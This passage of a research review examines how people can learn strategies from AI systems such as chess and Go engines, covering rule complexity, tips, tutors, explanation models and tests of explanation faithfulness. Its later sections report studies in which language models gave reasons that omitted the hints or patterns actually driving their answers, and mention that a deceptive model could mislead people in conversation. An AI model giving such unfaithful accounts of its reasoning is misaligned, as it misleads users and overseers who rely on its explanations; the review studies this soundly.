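A rule may also take too much mental effort to apply. The researchers measure this effort by adding up the symbols a person must keep in mind while applying the rule. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each square. Finding a single legal move takes 34: 12 to pose the question, 21 to hold the old and new boards together and 1 to register the answer. A rule can't be expected to help if following it takes at least as many symbols as solving the problem directly. "Complete a line" fails this test because players would do that anyway. Counting pairs passes because it saves players from checking every reply by the opponent.

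This is a sensible account of the three results, but the experiment barely tests it. The researchers estimated the limits of two and four clauses from their own participants' answers, and only one rule exceeded them. A strict correction for testing three kinds of position would also require p to be below about 0.017, which the harm meets but the benefit for win-in-two positions does not. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect in either direction. The researchers suggest that the adults already knew the game and that the schoolchildren had too much to take in.

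An eight-move line from AlphaZero would probably fall outside the window if a player had to learn it as a procedure. A cue such as "the attack has stalled, so look at the other wing" might fit inside the window, provided the player can work out the moves.

### Smaller steps and fewer words

A long rule may be easier to learn in stages. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this by teaching *merge sort*, which puts items in order by repeatedly merging two sorted groups into one, to online participants with no programming background. Some learned the simpler skill, merging, before sorting, and others learned sorting first. Learning merging first led to better understanding, and some people then rediscovered the idea of dividing the problem and combining the results. Adding explanations from machine-learned rules helped people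 adapt their strategies and perform better.

Ai and colleagues attribute the benefit to having fewer possibilities at each step. In the Island Game, this effect could be large. A learner who takes on seven clauses at once faces about 34 billion possible rules. If the first four clauses form a separate lesson, that lesson has about a million. The finished idea then becomes a third basic notion, so each of the last three clauses has 4 × 3³ = 108 possibilities, or about 1.3 million for all three. The two lessons together involve about 2.3 million rules. People surely don't search through rules one by one, but the calculation shows why it saves so much work to use an idea as a single unit.

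The 2025 trial in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* asked people to find the one faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best first test splits the suspects as evenly as possible. A test that leaves a fraction p of the suspects on one side yields

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With eight suspects, a split of four and four gives 1 bit, two and six gives 0.81, and one and seven gives 0.54. The researchers scored each answer by how much information the chosen test would provide.

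The analysis included 144 online participants, randomly assigned to three groups. One group of 40 learned only from practice with feedback, 42 also read short explanations written by experts, and 62 read longer ones written by language models. Everyone then answered 15 new questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The pipe and list questions have the same underlying logic as the circuit questions, so they tested whether participants could apply the idea to other problems.

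The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. Among them, people who read the short explanations did much better on circuits than people who had only practised (by about 1.1 standard deviations). The longer explanations gave no such benefit.

This result fits the idea of a cognitive window, because the short explanations concentrated on the central rule. But it comes from an exploratory search through subgroups, with an average of only about 19 of these stronger starters per lesson and a corrected p-value of 0.046. A new trial would have to recruit such people deliberately before anyone could rely on the result.

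### Flowcharts and tutors

The strategies in these experiments were human ideas that a program had relearned. In other research, a computer calculates the best way to plan, and the resulting strategies are less familiar.

*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) used a game in which a monkey climbs a tree. The tree has 12 hidden rewards on three levels and six possible paths to the top. Before choosing a path, a player can pay one dollar to reveal a reward, so the hard part is deciding which rewards to reveal and when to stop. Each reward has four possible values, so the optimal planner has to account for more than 16 million states of knowledge.

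No player could memorise a table of that size, so the researchers recorded 64 demonstrations by the planner and had a program search for a short set of logical conditions that would produce nearly the same clicks. They then converted these conditions by hand into a flowchart of plain questions.

When the largest rewards are at the top of the tree, players following the chart inspect top-level rewards until they find a 48, the maximum. If the best reward so far is 24, another click at the top has a one-in-four chance of revealing a 48, which is worth 24 points more. The click is therefore worth 6 points on average and costs 1. Players can stop inspecting that level once they find a 48 because no reward there is higher.

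The researchers created three versions of the game and compared each flowchart with the planner it came from.

| Where the large rewards are | Planner's average score | Flowchart's average score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top | 39.97 | 39.17 | 98% |
| At the bottom | 30.14 | 28.47 | 94% |
| Spread evenly | 9.33 | 7.03 | 75% |

A player who reveals nothing can expect a score of zero, so the last column shows how much of the benefit of planning each flowchart keeps. The third loses a quarter of it, although the paper says that all three do almost as well as the planner. In the first two versions, one level matters far more than the others, and a short rule can exploit that. In the third, the best click depends on the combination of rewards already revealed, which is harder to put into a few questions.

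For the version with large rewards at the top, Skirzyński and colleagues randomly assigned online participants to play with or without the flowchart. Among the 157 participants analysed, the median score was 36.80 with the chart and 33.25 without it. Those with the chart had it on the screen and earned a bonus for following it, but only 48 per cent of them made at least four fifths of their clicks in line with it, compared with 9 per cent of those without it.

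The chart stayed on screen throughout the test, so the experiment shows that people can follow the strategy but not that they learned it. The two groups also had different incentives, because people without the chart earned their bonus for points.

Frederick Callaway and colleagues, in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022), built a tutor for the same kind of planning game and tested people after its help was removed. When players looked in an unhelpful place, the tutor made them wait briefly and showed them where they should have looked under the optimal strategy. People who trained with the tutor later planned better than people who had practised in more conventional ways. The benefit carried over to a harder task and lasted beyond the training session.

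Players learned the strategy from the tutor's corrections to their own choices, without the tutor having to put it into words, much as a grandmaster might learn by trying moves against AlphaZero. But this method requires a measure of how good every choice is. A program can calculate this exactly for a tree with 12 rewards, but in chess even the strongest engine only estimates it.

### Turning a policy into a tip

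A tip is shorter than a flowchart, so choosing the right one matters more. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, define a tip as a single rule,

if ψ(s), then take action a,

where s is the current situation and ψ is a condition that is either true or false in it. When the condition holds, the person takes the recommended action. Otherwise they carry on as before. If π is the person's usual behaviour and J measures average total reward, the best tip ρ is the one that maximises

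J(π ⊕ ρ),

where π ⊕ ρ means "usual behaviour, except where the tip applies". The formula therefore favours tips that correct expensive mistakes, even if people make other mistakes more often. It doesn't reward a tip for making people act more like the machine unless this improves their results.

In an invented restaurant game, the chef can either put finished food on plates or stay free for the next burger. Players without a tip always have the chef plate food. The table shows how much time they would save by keeping the chef free.

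| Situation | Share of decisions | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Burger due, few plates waiting | 40% | 30 seconds |
| Burger due, many plates waiting | 10% | −10 seconds |
| No burger due | 50% | −20 seconds |

The optimal policy keeps the chef free only in the first situation and saves an average of 0.4 × 30 = 12 seconds per decision. The tip "if a burger is due, keep the chef free" saves 0.4 × 30 − 0.1 × 10 = 11 seconds. The simpler tip "always keep the chef free" saves 1 second. If players also pick up the wrong knife every time, which loses 1 second, a method based on the most frequent mistake would produce a tip about knives and also save 1 second.

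The best tip keeps 11 of the 12 seconds in one sentence, but it omits the exception for a crowded counter and doesn't explain why the chef should wait. These omissions would matter little in this restaurant. The tip would do more harm than good in a restaurant where a due burger coincided with a crowded counter more than three times as often as with a clear one. Players who knew only the tip would keep following it there, but knowing the reason for waiting could help them notice the change.

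The example treats each decision separately. In a real sequence, following a tip leads to situations the person rarely faced before, so old records are little help in predicting what would happen next. Testing every possible tip on people would cost too much, so Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri use an approximation that needs only existing records of how people play.

In one study, online participants managed a virtual kitchen by assigning tasks to workers with different skills, and some saw a tip from an algorithm. In one version, participants played the same kitchen three times. In the other, the chef left after two rounds, and participants had four more rounds to replace the strategy that had worked before. People who saw the algorithm's tip improved more than people who saw no tip or tips chosen by simpler methods.

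Bastani and colleagues also found that participants went beyond the literal advice as they gained experience. This suggests that a tip can point people towards a better way of playing and let them discover the rest. But participants used each tip in the kitchen it was written for, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tips helped them manage a different kitchen afterwards.

### Explaining by comparison

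Some explanations cover a single case. A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have changed the outcome. For example, a driver would have been under the legal alcohol limit after one fewer drink. A *causal explanation* of the same case would be that the driver was over the limit because of the number of drinks.

Greta Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual and causal explanations in an experiment on blood alcohol with 127 non-experts. Participants saw cases with one kind of explanation, or with none, and then predicted the outcomes of new cases. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports that participants were right 63.6 per cent of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4 per cent after causal ones and 59.0 per cent after none. Guessing between the two possible outcomes would give about 50 per cent. Counterfactual explanations therefore raised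 the margin over guessing from 9 points to 13.6, which is useful, but people were still wrong more than a third of the time.

The 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of explanation was too small to count as a real difference, but participants found counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more. In the circuit trial, language models acting as judges rated the long explanations higher, although these taught people nothing extra. Readers' satisfaction and model ratings are therefore not safe substitutes for testing what people can do.

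Kenny and colleagues propose a different shortcut, in which language models take the test in place of human participants. They tried 14 models on adaptations of five earlier human studies, including Warren's, and checked whether the models' results ranked the explanations in the same order as the human results. Agreement was positive overall but varied between models and tasks. They point out that a model is certain to rank two explanations correctly if its errors on them differ by less than the gap between the human scores. For counterfactual and causal explanations, the errors would have to differ by less than 2.2 points. Such simulations could rule out very poor lessons before a trial with people, but they are unlikely to show which of two similarly effective lessons is better.

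Comparison can also connect a new strategy with one the learner already knows. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) studied people who had learned how one AI system makes predictions and then had to understand a related one. Each system multiplies every factor by a weight and adds up the results. In an invented example, a system for heart disease gives body mass index a weight of 2, chest pain 6 and blood glucose 1, while a system for diabetes gives them 2, 0 and 4. Someone who knows the first set of weights could memorise the second from scratch, or learn that chest pain no longer counts and glucose counts four times as much.

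In user studies on health risks and air pollution, people who learned the changes between two AI systems did best. They remembered the factors better, and their decisions followed the second system more closely than those of people who learned the two systems separately, but they found the task more mentally demanding. The studies measured how well people understood an AI system, not whether they made better decisions about health or pollution. The approach is still promising for experts, because an experienced player or engineer already has a detailed strategy to compare with a machine's.

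### Do machine strategies survive between people?

A strategy that people can learn only from a machine will disappear from practice when they lose access to the machine. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether people pass such a strategy on to others. Participants chose routes through a network in which each step brought a gain or a loss. The best routes began with losses that led to larger gains, and people seldom found this strategy themselves.

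The researchers arranged players in generations, each able to learn from the one before. In some populations, the first generation included machine players that used the strategy. Later generations consisted only of people, and the strategy survived among them. The researchers conclude that this happens only when people would rarely find the strategy alone, can learn it, and gain a clear advantage from it.

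A clear advantage matters so much because it helps learners find a teacher who knows the strategy. Suppose each generation has eight players, everyone in the first knows the strategy, and half the people who learn from someone who knows it succeed. If learners pick their teachers at random, the share who know it halves each time, falling to about 3 per cent after five generations of learners. If everyone can see the scores and learns from the best player, the strategy dies out only when all eight learners fail. The chance of that is 1 in 256 per generation, so the strategy has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving all five.

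The advantage of AlphaZero's ideas is harder to see. A queen manoeuvre that slightly improves a grandmaster's chances would take many games to show up in the results, and until then other players would have little reason to copy it. A new corner sequence in Go spreads more easily because any player can check it with an engine. But Go professionals can consult their engines every day, while Brinkmann's populations had no machine after the first generation. The popularity of AI openings therefore doesn't show that people could preserve them without an engine.

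### From novices to professionals

It is unclear how far these findings apply to experts. An expert can treat a complicated pattern as a single unit, so a rule that overwhelms a beginner may be short for an expert. Students in the Island Game managed more clauses than the online workers, which may reflect this, but only 13 students took part. In the circuit trial, also, only participants who started out stronger seemed to benefit from explanations.

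Experts also have disadvantages as learners. They have less room to improve, as the adults who already knew noughts and crosses showed, and they have habits to overcome. Educational psychologists have found an *expertise reversal effect*, in which detailed guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who already have their own way of organising a subject. Explanations that work best for online workers could therefore be unsuitable for grandmasters.

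Evidence from working professionals is scarce. Bastani and colleagues describe research in which hospital doctors learned from better-performing colleagues to order laboratory tests early in a patient's visit. This shows that a simple tip can change expert practice, but people found the tip, not a machine. Another study, which Kenny and colleagues use in their comparison, gave explanations to 70 healthcare professionals and measured how much the professionals improved an AI system, not how much they learned from it.

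The closest case comes from eye medicine, where neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which doctors had not known how to do. Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, examined images that highlighted what such a network responded to, and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They tested all 14 on new photographs, and nine held up. They then tested those nine on another set, and five held up, including longer blood vessels with more branches in male eyes.

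The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance before the training and significantly better afterwards. Testing the signs on fresh images first was important because it showed that the doctors were learning something true about eyes and not just a quirk of one network.

The main result compares the same doctors before and after the lesson, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The doctors also had no expertise in identifying a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, because their work doesn't require it. They had no established method to unlearn and started at chance, much like the novices in the other experiments. Teaching them a new sign of a disease they already diagnose would be a harder test, because the sign would have to improve on what they can already see.

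## Can a system explain its strategy in words, and do the words match what it does?

The ophthalmologists could learn the signs of a patient's sex because researchers had first put them into words. Users of chess engines have to put the engine's strategy into words themselves. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes an interview in which the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand says people can still disagree with an engine but "have lost the ability to explain why".

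A language model can write fluent comments on a chess engine's moves, but a comment may give a plausible reason that played no part in the engine's choice. Suppose AlphaZero plays Qc1 and a language model writes that the queen is heading for c4. A strong player can check that the plan works, but AlphaZero might have rated the move highly for some other reason, such as a defensive point that the comment leaves out.

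A *faithful explanation* gives the factors that produced the system's choice. An unfaithful explanation can still make sense as chess, and a learner may be satisfied with it. But the learner also uses the reason to decide where else to try the idea, and if it isn't the real reason, they will probably try the idea in the wrong positions.

### A commentator beside the engine

The simplest design keeps the program that chooses the move separate from the one that explains it. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), a language model receives a move that has already been chosen, along with chess concepts detected in an expert network, and writes the commentary. Earlier systems passed on the engine's calculations, which are hard for language models to interpret.

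In an invented example, the detectors score three concepts from 0 to 1 before and after a move. King safety stays at 0.5, control of the centre rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and rook activity rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The comment would naturally be about the centre, which changed most. But a move changes many things at once, and the largest change may be a side effect. Like probes, the detectors find only concepts that already have names, so the commentator will describe a novel AI strategy in the nearest familiar terms.

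The researchers evaluated the commentary using another language model as a judge, with an expert chess model to help check the facts. Such a judge can detect false statements about the board, but it can't determine why the engine chose the move.

Cui and colleagues used a player instead of a judge, testing whether someone who reads a description of the engine's strategy can then play it. For each puzzle, they included the engine's best move at every turn and the opponent's three strongest replies. If the solver has three moves to make, that gives 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 positions to describe. Including all of the opponent's roughly 35 legal replies each time would give 1,261.

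A language model turned this tree into a few sentences, and a player used them to solve the puzzle. At each turn, the researchers tried several replies by the opponent and continued with the one that the player handled worst. They then converted the engine's verdict on the final position into a chance of winning,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)),

where c is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. An extra pawn gives about 0.59, and three extra pawns give 0.75.

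The table shows the scores of two language models on 100 puzzles. OpenAI's o3, the stronger of the two players, wrote the descriptions.

| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description of the engine's strategy | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The full tree as data | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Best possible | 0.877 | 0.877 |

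A good description helped nearly as much as the whole tree. The names of the concepts did not help o3, because knowing that a position contains a fork doesn't tell a player which piece should give it. Names might help more in a position like the one with Qc1, where the hard part is thinking of the other wing at all, but puzzles with sharp, forced solutions can't test that.

A commentator can mislead readers about the source of an idea. When o3 wrote a description from the concept names alone, gpt-oss-120b's score rose to 0.475. The researchers read the descriptions and found that o3 had added concrete moves of its own, which a reader would have taken for part of the strategy.

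Thirty university students also played 30 puzzles from a children's chess book, some with no help, some with the book's explanations and some with o3's.

| Opponent's replies | No help | Book | o3 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expected one only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.722 |
| The worst of three | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.722 |

Students given o3's text closed 56 per cent of the gap between unaided and best play when they faced the expected replies, and students given the book closed 45 per cent. The figures were 27 per cent for o3's text and 33 per cent for the book when they faced the more awkward replies. The students' scores varied a lot, so neither difference is reliable. Still, the pattern makes sense if o3 mostly wrote out the main line while the book's author explained the idea behind it.

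The students had the text in front of them as they played, so they were following advice. It is still unknown whether any learning transferred. The study shows that language models are imperfect substitutes for human readers. In the harder test, o3 gained more from its own descriptions than from the book's, while the students gained more from the book's.

### One model that plays and explains

A separate commentator can't influence the move, because the engine has already made it. Two projects in 2026 trained a single language model to both choose moves and explain them.

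In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built LoGos, which writes out its reasoning before choosing a Go move. They used KataGo to analyse 10 million positions from human games and put the results into a fixed template: whose turn it is, several candidate moves with their likely continuations, a summary and a final choice. They trained a general language model on these texts, on 100,000 human comments about Go positions, and on worked solutions in mathematics and programming. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly and for accurately estimating the chance of winning.

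On a test of 1,000 positions, LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 87.8 per cent for a network that imitates top amateurs and professionals. A smaller version of LoGos scored about 88 per cent when trained with the template, but stayed below 50 per cent when trained on moves alone. Writing out an analysis evidently helped the model learn, though the engine's move sequences in the template may have helped more than the sentences around them.

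Several top amateurs then judged a sample of LoGos's answers.

| Explanation | Good move | Bad move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

The moves were right 96.5 per cent of the time, but the explanations were right only about 55 per cent of the time. Of the 218 good moves, 37 came with an incorrect explanation. Four of the eight bad moves came with a correct one, although eight is too few to support a firm conclusion. The training reward can explain the gap, since it depended on the move and the estimated chance of winning and not on whether the explanation was true.

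Some of the faults were in vocabulary. Go has more than 600 technical terms for patterns of stones, and LoGos sometimes used the wrong one. Other faults were harder to judge. For example, the phrase "establishing strong positional influence" is rarely false, but it fits so many opening moves that it rarely helps explain a particular one.

The chess model QUEEN goes further by letting its language model read an engine's internal numbers. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a network from the Leela project to a small general-purpose language model. They first trained only the connection and some new vocabulary, leaving both models unchanged. The training used questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces stand on the g-file, which can give check, and what would attack d5 after a given sequence of moves.

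After learning the format from 15,000 explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model improved through seven rounds of the following procedure:

1. It explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the positions after each of those moves. If its best move there is a mistake according to Stockfish, the procedure starts again from that position.
3. Another language model merges the three explanations into one for the original position, with instructions to add nothing new.
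4. A filter discards the merged explanation if its line of play contains an illegal move or is worse than the old one.
5. The model trains on what is left.

This is AlphaZero's training loop with sentences in place of numbers.

QUEEN's estimated rating on the chess site Lichess rose from 1,782 to 2,697, compared with 2,071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,730 for the median grandmaster there. Each estimate is based on 32 games and has a standard error of roughly 50 points or more, so QUEEN is clearly ahead of Sol, but how it compares with a typical grandmaster is uncertain.

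The first move that QUEEN recommended was sound in 97.1 per cent of ordinary positions, but the whole line it gave in support was free of mistakes in only 66.6 per cent. A reader who studies these lines will therefore meet a mistake about one time in three.

The prose was weaker still. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess ideas, behind three general language models that play far worse. Sol gave its own explanations the highest mark, which makes the ranking somewhat less reliable. But the researchers accept the weakness and explain it well. Stockfish checks the moves in every round, but nothing checks the ideas, so if the model calls something a pin when it isn't, the error can pass into the next round's training material.

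Another of their experiments suggests that strong play doesn't require good explanations. They trained a second version that started from template sentences based on Stockfish's old hand-written scoring rules. After three rounds, it was rated 2,497, compared with 2,346 for QUEEN at the same stage.

### What gets lost in words

QUEEN remains weaker than the Leela network it reads from. Bhaskar and colleagues call this gap a form of *verbalization debt*, a term from *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026). That study trained two versions of a language model that works with a chess program. One received the program's internal state directly, and the other received the program's output as text. The text version did worse, most clearly on tasks that required tracking several steps or using signals that are hard to express. Training didn't improve its commentary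 or its judgments of how interesting a puzzle is.

This is consistent with the puzzle results, in which a few sentences worked almost as well as the whole tree, because the two studies passed on different things. The tree consists of moves, which are easy to write down. An internal state includes how the network evaluates a position, and any text about it will cover only part of that evaluation. Qc1 probably depends more on this kind of evaluation than a forced win does.

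### Do machine concepts need new words?

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that explanations lose meaning partly because we lack the right words. People and machines categorize the world differently, so a machine's concept may have no human name, and the closest existing word has the wrong associations. They propose *neologisms*, new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A good neologism is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

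A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its *embedding*. To add a word, a researcher creates a new embedding e and freezes everything else in the model. Each training example has a request x that contains the new word, an answer y⁺ that shows the concept, and an answer y⁻ that doesn't. In simplified form, training looks for the e that maximises

log p(y⁺ | x, e) − log p(y⁻ | x, e),

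where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Since nothing else in the model can change, whatever it learns has to fit into the one new word, and requests without that word work as before.

In modest tests, one new word gave better control over the length of answers, and another made repeated answers more varied. People already understand length and variety and can measure them, so the experiment showed that a model can learn a new word, but not that a person can learn a machine's concept from such a word.

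Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and Oyvind Tafjord came closer in a follow-up later that year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They asked models to describe the new words they had learned, then tested each description by putting it into a request in place of the word and checking whether the model still behaved the same way. Some descriptions passed. They also found what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that affect a model the same way as the new word but seem unrelated to it to people. A description can therefore have the right effect on a model without teaching a person anything.

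The opposing view is that existing words in new combinations are enough. They were enough to describe the attack on KataGo, and the successful descriptions in the follow-up study reproduced a new word's effect in plain English. A new word also has to be explained before it is useful. A coach who tells a player that a position calls for "blick" still has to give examples or a definition, and the definition will use existing words.

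I think lessons on AlphaZero's concepts have to start with examples, as the second view holds, and that names become useful later, as the first view holds, once players can recognise what they refer to. Go players have over 600 terms so that they don't have to describe a move like the shoulder hit from scratch every time. A short name lets them discuss an idea, look it up and build further ideas on it.

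QUEEN gives some practical support to the worry about old associations. It adds 76 new vocabulary items, one for each square and one for each type of piece in each colour, partly because a language model's embeddings for "bishop" and "knight" include meanings unrelated to chess.

### Teaching through conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems explain themselves through conversation, rather than through a written explanation that is the same for every reader. The system would build a mental model of what the user knows and use it to help the user understand the system better. Kim and colleagues hope, among other things, that people could learn superhuman concepts this way. Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study, in which the grandmasters could not ask questions.

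The Qc1 position shows what a picture of the learner could add. A player chooses Rxh5. Suppose the tutor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the player believes the attack is winning, and a 40 per cent chance that the player believes White is in trouble and has to save the game. It asks who stands better. A player who thinks White is in trouble would say "Black" nine times out of ten, and one who believes in the attack would say so one time in ten. If the answer is "Black", the chance that the player thinks White is in trouble rises to

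(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86.

The tutor should then explain why White stands well and leave the details of the failed attack for later. The numbers are invented, but the diagnosis fits the grandmaster in the study, who chose Rxh5 as the only move that would equalise.

AlphaZero can't hold such a conversation. Either a separate language model would have to explain its moves, with the problems of commentary described above, or the two would have to share a network, as in QUEEN. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may sacrifice completeness for interaction, and that it is less suited to high-stakes safety work because a deceptive model could mislead people through the conversation. Deception is less of a concern with a chess tutor, though its explanations can still be wrong.

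Teaching through conversation is hard to evaluate because the learner's replies shape the lesson. Two people get different lessons, and nobody can rerun a lesson with the same person. A trial can still randomly assign people to a conversation or a fixed text, then test everyone on the same new puzzles. It would also need a third group that talks to a language model with no access to the engine. Otherwise, any benefit might come entirely from good tutoring rather than from the engine's strategy.

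### Putting know-how into words

Like engines, human experts often can't explain how they do what they do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could work out such knowledge from experts' behaviour and pass it on to novices.

The skill was replying to a child who has just made an arithmetic mistake. The researchers gave GPT-4o a set of 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a list of steps. This contrast between better and worse replies resembles the one Schut and colleagues drew between lines of play. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed from interviews with four expert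 tutors.

They then randomly assigned people with no experience of maths tutoring to different guides. The 456 people left after exclusions each replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts'.

| Guide | Gap to experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 |
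| By GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.48 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

The best guide scored about half a point higher than the one from the interviews. Most of that difference came from caring, where it led by 0.82 points. The two guides did not differ significantly on usefulness, which the researchers define as helping pupils find and correct their own mistakes. The best guide tells tutors to start by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, and around 60 per cent of the replies written with it opened with something like "Good try".

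The effect is real, but the expertise is rather thin. GPT-4o also wrote the best-performing guide and marked the answers. Eight experienced tutors checked a sample of its marks, and their rankings agreed with GPT-4o's fairly well on caring (correlation 0.79) and less well on usefulness (0.54). No pupils took part, so nobody knows whether they would have learned more from the warmer replies.

The method should in principle also work for engines, since an engine can produce endless examples of expert behaviour but no explanations. A language model could compare AlphaZero's choices with those of a weaker version in thousands of positions and write a guide for players. But Cho and colleagues measured whether the guide helps, and a guide can help without accurately describing what the experts do. With an engine, researchers can check both whether the guide helps players and whether it matches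 how the engine plays.

### Changing the reason to see whether the move changes

The most direct way to test a stated reason is to change the position so that the reason no longer applies. If the system chose the move for that reason, it should now choose a different move.

In a chess position simple enough to check by hand, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on a1 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White can capture the bishop, but Re8 is checkmate. A system plays Re8 and explains that the black king has no escape square. We can test this explanation with three changes to the position.

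| Change | Effect | Move that fits the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | The king is trapped | Re8 |
| Black's pawn goes from h7 to h6 | The king can escape to h7 | Rxa1 |
| White's pawn goes from h2 to h3 | No effect on the black king | Re8 |
| Black's pawn goes to h6 and White gets a bishop on d3 | The new bishop guards h7, so the king is trapped again | Re8 |

If a system still plays Re8 after Black's pawn moves to h6, it was not relying on the escape squares, even if it wrote that it was. The harmless change on White's side detects a system that switches moves whenever anything looks different. The last row distinguishes the stated reason from a cruder rule, such as "give check on e8 when the pawn is on h7", which would pass the other tests but fail this one.

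Passing all four tests shows that the stated reason predicts the system's choices, but not that the words helped make them. A chess engine that produces no words, paired with a separate commentator, would also pass, because any strong player takes the bishop once the mate is no longer available.

Subtler reasons are harder to remove without changing something else. The point of AlphaZero's 9.Bg5 was to lure Black's pawn to h6. Putting the pawn on h6 beforehand would be a poor test of this, because the pawn could then take the bishop, and AlphaZero would certainly stop playing 9.Bg5 for that reason alone. A better test starts after the bishop has reached e3 and compares the position with Black's pawn on h6 to the same position with the pawn on h7. If the explanation is right, AlphaZero should play the queen sacrifice only when the pawn is on h6.

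When a model writes its reasoning before it answers, researchers can also edit the text. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, the model wasn't depending on those words. The results varied greatly from task to task. LoGos would be a good subject for a similar test. In one game its written reasoning favored the point R8 over R14, partly because White had already invested stones in the lower right corner. Researchers could change the sentence to say that White had neglected that corner, or keep the sentence and remove the stones from the board. Seeing which changes alter the move would show whether LoGos depends on the words, the stones or both.

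In an example from Bhaskar and colleagues, QUEEN describes the position, names the best move and then gives the line that justifies it. The model writes from left to right, so the sentences after the move can't have caused it, although they may describe something the network had already computed.

The researchers tested a related possibility, that QUEEN simply copies Leela's choice and makes up a reason afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8 per cent of the time. This rules out simple copying, but QUEEN could still choose its moves independently and invent the explanations afterwards.

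Researchers can also give a model a reason to choose an answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions and wrote arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, a team at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date, but the test works on any model. In a chess version, researchers could mention that a famous grandmaster likes a certain move, then count how often the model switches to that move and attributes its choice to the position instead.

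All of these tests need a reason specific enough that someone can edit the position to remove it. "The king has no escape square" is specific enough, but "strong positional influence" in Go is not, because no one can say which stone to take away. The edited positions would also make good lessons. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts saw examples of where an idea works, and a pair of positions that differ by one pawn would have shown them where it stops working.
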